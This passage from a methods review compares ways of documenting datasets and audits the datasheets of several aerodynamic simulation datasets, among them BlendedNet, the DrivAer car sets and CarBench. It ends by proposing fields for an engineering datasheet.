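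Data journals took another approach. *Scientific Data*, launched in 2014, publishes data descriptors, which describe a dataset and don't need to contain new scientific findings. Authors explain their methods, list the files and provide evidence that the data are reliable in a section on technical validation. For a simulated dataset, a comparison with wind-tunnel measurements would naturally go there. A datasheet has a few questions about validation but no comparable section. The technical briefs in the *Journal of Mechanical Design* resemble data descriptors, but they must put more emphasis on applications and have no separate validation section.

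Datasheets have joined existing practice most clearly in medicine. DAIMS (Datasheets for AI and Medical Datasets), which appeared in 2025, extends the datasheet form created by Gebru and colleagues. It adds a data dictionary, which defines each column of a table, and a checklist of 24 requirements for preparing data in a standard way. A program checks some of these requirements. The dictionary would be just as useful for engineering tables, where it could record that an efficiency of 0 marks a compressor that doesn't work.

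Datasheets have not replaced the older standards. Microarray databases still follow MIAME, and data journals have kept their own article format. Xiong and colleagues attribute the success of GenBank and the Materials Project, a public database of calculated material properties, to standard metadata, permanent identifiers and curators. These collections hold large numbers of similar entries, so a fixed set of fields describes most of them well. Engineering datasets vary more, from compressor tables to recordings of design meetings, so a general form with open questions is more useful for them.

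## Case reports: how engineering datasets are documented

The five main datasets in these case reports contain simulations of airflow around aircraft or cars. Each has its own research paper, and Faez Ahmed, who co-wrote the DATED guidelines, is an author of three of those papers. The datasets are therefore not a random sample, and we can't use them to estimate how many engineering datasets have a datasheet or how good the average datasheet is. They are probably better documented than most, because a case report needs published information about the dataset.

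### The BlendedNet datasheet

*BlendedNet* (Sung, Elrefaie and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 999 blended wing bodies, which are aircraft whose body and wings form one continuous lifting surface. Each shape is defined by nine proportions and angles. The researchers simulated each shape at several combinations of altitude, speed and angle to the airflow, which gave 8,830 usable simulations. A separate test set has 870 simulations of another 100 shapes. For each simulation, the dataset includes the overall lift and drag, and the pressure and friction at points all over the surface.

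The paper includes a datasheet with 21 questions, arranged in the same seven groups as the 50 questions by Gebru and colleagues. Nine of the 50 apply only to people, so a list for aircraft can reasonably be shorter, but 21 is about half of the remaining 41.

| Group | What the BlendedNet datasheet covers | Questions it drops from the 2021 list |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Number of simulations, contents of the files, missing data | Whether the data are a sample of a larger set; errors and duplicates |
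| Collection | Solver, dates, staff, convergence criterion | How the makers validated the values |
| Processing | A statement that there was none beyond the usual solver output | Whether the makers kept the raw data |
| Uses | Suitable tasks, past uses, ways to measure performance | Tasks to avoid |
| Maintenance | Who is responsible, how to send corrections, version control | A list of known errors; support for older versions |

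Several of the datasheet's answers are better than usual. It records that the simulations took about three weeks in March 2025, whereas only 19% of the popular datasets in the audit of four repositories had a documented collection period. It also gives the solver, NASA's FUN3D, and the exact convergence limits, although the general list has no specific question about either.

Two questions are new or reworded for engineers. One covers the tasks "in Engineering Design" that the dataset suits. The other covers performance metrics, a subject Gebru and colleagues included in their 2018 draft and later dropped. The answer on metrics lists four error measures without choosing one, so two teams could follow it and still publish scores that are not comparable. The wording of the questions suggests somebody adapted the form for engineering design, but the datasheet gives no source for its template,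 so it is unclear whether Sung and colleagues wrote the questions themselves.

The datasheet's most serious omission is the question about tasks to avoid. In the paper's list of limitations, Sung and colleagues warn that some shapes may be unrealistic or structurally impossible, because the sampling did not require them to be stable or manufacturable. They add that the lowest-drag design is unlikely to make a practical aircraft. An engineer searching the data for low drag would be drawn to that design, and someone who read only the datasheet would not know about the problem.

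The datasheet, printed in a conference paper, answers the licence question with "An MIT License is being considered." A company can't rely on that, so it has to check the actual terms on the dataset's page at Harvard Dataverse, the repository that hosts it. Once the makers choose a licence, they can't easily correct the printed answer, but they could update a datasheet stored with the data.

### Simulations that didn't converge

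BlendedNet addresses missing data by describing the dataset as "the complete set of CFD simulation cases which sufficiently converged". Sung and colleagues kept a simulation only if its density residual fell below 10<sup>−5</sup> and its turbulence residual below 10<sup>−4</sup> within a fixed number of steps. Residuals measure how far a solver's current solution is from satisfying the equations.

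Neither the paper nor the datasheet gives the number of simulations the team started. The paper's abstract mentions about nine per shape and a table in it about ten, and the difference has a large effect on the estimated number of failures:

| Assumed runs per shape | Runs on the 999 shapes | Dropped | Runs on the 100 test shapes | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8,991 | 161 (1.8%) | 900 | 30 (3.3%) |
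| 10 | 9,990 | 1,160 (11.6%) | 1,000 | 130 (13.0%) |

The failures were probably not spread evenly, which makes the 11.6% failure rate more of a concern. The simulated aircraft met the air at angles from −10° to 20°. At steep angles, the air separates from the upper surface and swirls unpredictably, so a solver that assumes the flow doesn't change over time may never reach a solution. Extreme shapes are also harder to mesh well.

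If the team ran ten simulations per shape, with the angles spread evenly, a sixth of them, or 1,665, would have been above 15°. If all 1,160 failures were in that range, only 505 simulations would remain there, a loss of 70%. A surrogate model trained on the remaining simulations would have little data on stall, the sudden loss of lift that designers particularly need to predict.

The team's next dataset, *BlendedNet++* (2025), supports this explanation. Sung, Elrefaie and colleagues improved the automatic meshing and narrowed the range of angles to between −8° and 16°. They generated about 10,000 shapes for training and 2,500 for testing, and simulated each once. Although the new limit on the density residual was 1,000 times stricter, 9,992 training simulations and 2,500 test simulations passed. Better meshes and less extreme angles evidently made convergence easier, but the team changed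 both at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

The BlendedNet++ paper also reports that the mesh used to compute its labels had an error of up to 5% in lift and 8% in drag compared with a much finer mesh. Sung and colleagues accepted these errors because the coarser mesh cut computing time by about 80%. If a design's lift were 5% too high and its drag 8% too low, its lift-to-drag ratio would be 14% too high.

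Sung and colleagues trained a model to generate aircraft with a chosen lift-to-drag ratio, then ran one design for each of 2,500 flight conditions through FUN3D. In one of the paper's best results, the designs matched their targets with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. As in the compressor experiment, a check with the same solver can't reveal errors in the solver or its mesh. The paper lists comparisons with wind-tunnel measurements as future work.

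Users also need to know that the training and test data cover different flight conditions, because training on more of the data doesn't always give better results. The training data go up to 40,000 feet, whereas the test data stop at 18,000 feet, the ceiling for a class of small military drones. When the team trained the Transolver model on only the 3,860 simulations from the lower altitudes, its median pressure error was about a tenth of what it had been with all 9,992. Another model, FiLMNet, did better with the full set.

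### Three car datasets compared

The licences and shared origins of DrivAerNet++ and DrivAerStar affect who can combine them, but engineers also need to know how their makers calculated drag. A newer, narrower dataset, *DrivAerRim* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), puts 904 different wheel rims on one car and changes nothing else.

All three use solvers that calculate an average flow and leave out the rapid swirling of the air. A turbulence model, a set of extra equations, estimates the effect of that swirling. Engineers can choose from several such models, including SST k-ω and realizable k-ε.

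| | DrivAerNet++ | DrivAerStar | DrivAerRim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | About 8,000 cars | 12,000 cars | 904 rims on one car |
| Solver | OpenFOAM, version 11 | STAR-CCM+ | STAR-CCM+, version 2506 |
| Turbulence model | SST k-ω | SST k-ω | Realizable k-ε |
| Mesh cells | 24 million | About 12 million | About 98 million |
| Comparison with wind tunnel | Drag within 3% for fastbacks and 5% for other types | Average drag error of 1.04% on three cars | Changes in drag from two modifications |
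| Split | 5,819 training, 1,148 validation, 1,154 test | Several descriptions | None in the paper |
| Where users get the data | Harvard Dataverse | Through a project website | Hugging Face, revision b4831bd |

The validation figures measure different things, so they are not a basis for ranking the datasets. DrivAerStar's 1.04% is the average for the three baseline cars (1.12%, 0.82% and 1.17%) from which its makers produced the other shapes. Building 12,000 physical models would be impractical, but the figure is weaker evidence for a car that differs greatly from all three. DrivAerRim's makers tested whether the solver predicts changes in drag, which is more relevant to choosing a rim, but the car in that test had a more detailed underside than the one in the dataset.

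The same test shows why the name of the solver is not enough. Xia and colleagues tried four turbulence models in STAR-CCM+ and compared them with measurements from Volvo's wind tunnel. The figures below are approximate reductions in the drag coefficient:

| Source | Closing the openings in the rims | Adding deflectors in front of the front wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Realizable k-ε | 0.006 | 0.010 |
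| Lag elliptic blending k-ε | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| SST k-ω | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| SST k-ω, adjusted | 0.014 | 0.011 |

SST k-ω overestimated how much closed rims reduce the drag coefficient by about 0.016. Across the dataset's 904 rims, the drag coefficient varies only from 0.2334 to 0.2551, a range of 0.0217, so an error of 0.016 could easily change which rims look best. The other two car datasets use SST k-ω. Their meshes and treatment of the turning wheels differ, so the error may not be the same, but an engineer comparing wheels with them would have good reason to check.

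The makers also handled failed runs differently. Xia and colleagues traced most failures to defects in the rim shapes, repaired those shapes and reran the simulations until all 904 had converged. Users therefore don't have to wonder whether failed runs left out certain kinds of rim.

DrivAerStar's paper is harder to interpret because it gives two figures for its final quality check that don't fit together without further explanation. Qiu and colleagues report discarding the simulations with the lowest 5% of quality scores and keeping only the top 60%. The 12,000 published simulations could be the top 60% of 20,000, with 8,000 dropped, or 12,000 could be the number before the check, in which case only 7,200 passed. Users who knew which shapes had scored badly could avoid relying on a surrogate model for similar ones.

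The description of DrivAerStar's mesh is also inconsistent. Near the car's surface, the mesh has several thin layers of cells to capture the slow air there. One part of the paper gives six layers with a total thickness of less than 24 mm, and another gives eight layers with a total of about 0.114 mm, but the formula beside the second figure yields 0.082 mm. These may be writing errors, but anyone who wants to add a car to the dataset with the same method has to guess the settings.

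The paper also describes its data split differently in three places: as 150 test cars of each body type, as an 80/20 division, and as 150 independently generated test cars. Different experiments may have used different splits, but to compare a new model with the published scores, a reader needs a list of the cars in each test.

Qiu and colleagues answered yes to the conference checklist's question about whether new data were well documented, and referred readers to the project's website. Much of their documentation is detailed, including the range of each of the 20 shape parameters, but it also contains inconsistencies that a yes/no question can't detect.

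### Counting and scoring the cars in DrivAerNet++

*DrivAerNet++* (Elrefaie, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported 8,000 cars and came with both a datasheet and Croissant metadata. The CarBench paper, which shares two authors with it, gives the number as 8,150, but the three parts of the official split add up to 8,121. The CarBench team explains that the 29 cars missing from the split lack complete data on surface pressure, which the benchmark's models have to predict. Someone who wants to predict only drag might still be able to use them. Without the team's explanation, a user might look for 29 files that were never part of the benchmark.

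The dataset also combines simulations from two periods. Elrefaie and colleagues added 4,000 new simulations to the 4,000 in an earlier dataset, DrivAerNet. The new ones used 24 million mesh cells each, compared with 8 to 16 million in the original. A column with each car's mesh size would let users test whether the difference affects the drag values.

In *CarBench*, Elrefaie and colleagues tested whether a model could make predictions for one of three car body types after training only on the other two. About two-thirds of the cars in the benchmark, 5,332 of 8,121, are fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. When Transolver was trained without notchbacks, which have a separate boot, its relative error on them was 0.17. When it was trained without fastbacks, its error on them was 0.49, but it also had fewer than half as many training cars, so the body type wasn't the only difference.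 Even so, a user who wants to make predictions for a new type of car should know how many similar cars the dataset contains.

How researchers score a model can matter as much as the data. CarBench's models predict pressure at 10,000 points, but the full surface mesh has about 455,000 on average. Researchers can estimate the remaining values by interpolating from nearby points, or have the model predict every point directly. On a sample of 61 cars, the most accurate model, AB-UPT, had an error of 0.269 with interpolation and 0.135 without it, so two teams using the same cars and error formula could get scores that differ by about a factor of two. Interpolation also made the best models look more alike than they were.

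### What happens when details are missing

When Qiu and colleagues compared their dataset with others, they could not find the range of DrivAerML's wall distances, which measure how close the first layer of mesh cells is to the car's surface. They also had to estimate the precision of its drag values from a graph. Other researchers may now copy that estimate from a table without noticing that it was read from a graph. Xia and colleagues add that the wheels don't turn in DrivAerML's simulations, unlike those in the other DrivAer datasets they compared, so a merged table would mix results for turning and stationary wheels.

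The split that Tangsali and colleagues proposed for DrivAerML leaves only 48 cars for testing, which CarBench describes as too few for firm conclusions. On CarBench's own 1,154 test cars, the errors of the two best models differed by 0.0099, with an uncertainty of about ±0.0017. With 48 similar cars, the uncertainty would be about ±0.008, almost as large as the difference itself.

Another dataset, SHIFT-SUV, has changed in size. Qiu and colleagues report 1,000 simulations, while the CarBench paper reports about 2,000 designs. Xia and colleagues call it a growing collection, which probably explains the difference. If a paper gives only the dataset's name, readers can't tell how much of the data the authors used. DrivAerRim's makers avoided this problem by tying their paper to a particular revision on Hugging Face, so users can tell if the dataset has changed since.

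A dataset can have a revision number without anyone having committed to maintain it. BlendedNet's datasheet lists the two laboratories responsible for maintenance and gives the authors as the contact for corrections. The papers on DrivAerStar and DrivAerRim contain no comparable plan.

### Fields for an engineering datasheet

A datasheet for simulated designs could keep most of the general questions and add or sharpen these fields:

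| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and failures | The number of runs started, repaired and dropped, and where the failures lie in the design space | BlendedNet could be missing 2% or 12% of its runs |
| Solver | Its name, version and turbulence model | Closing the rims saves 0.006 or 0.022, depending on the turbulence model |
| Mesh | The number of cells, the layers near the surface, and the difference from a finer mesh | In BlendedNet++, the mesh causes drag errors of up to 8% |
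| Convergence criterion | The limits, and how the makers averaged the final values | DrivAerRim's makers accepted variations in drag of up to 0.003, but two rims may differ by less |
| Operating and boundary conditions | Ranges of speed, altitude and angle, and whether parts such as wheels move | BlendedNet++ covers different altitudes in training and testing |
| Mix of designs | The parameter ranges and the number of designs of each type | A model trained without fastbacks predicted them badly |
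| Validation | The designs and quantities the makers compared with measurements | DrivAerStar's 1.04% applies to three cars |
| Split and scoring | A list of the designs in each part, and the exact scoring method | Interpolation doubled a model's error in CarBench |
| Uses to avoid | Known unrealistic designs and conditions the data don't cover | BlendedNet's lowest-drag aircraft is probably not practical |
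| Version and size | A revision number, the number of designs, and the reason for any exclusions | SHIFT-SUV has 1,000 or 2,000 designs, depending on the paper |
| Licence and maintenance | The final terms, a contact person, and plans for corrections | BlendedNet's published datasheet leaves the licence undecided |

Software could fill in many of these fields. DrivAerRim used a script to submit each job to the computing cluster and monitor its progress, and a similar script could count the failures and record the solver's version and the size of each mesh. An engineer who knows the designs has to write the entries on validation and uses to avoid. BlendedNet's engineers had already written the warning and only needed to copy it into the datasheet.
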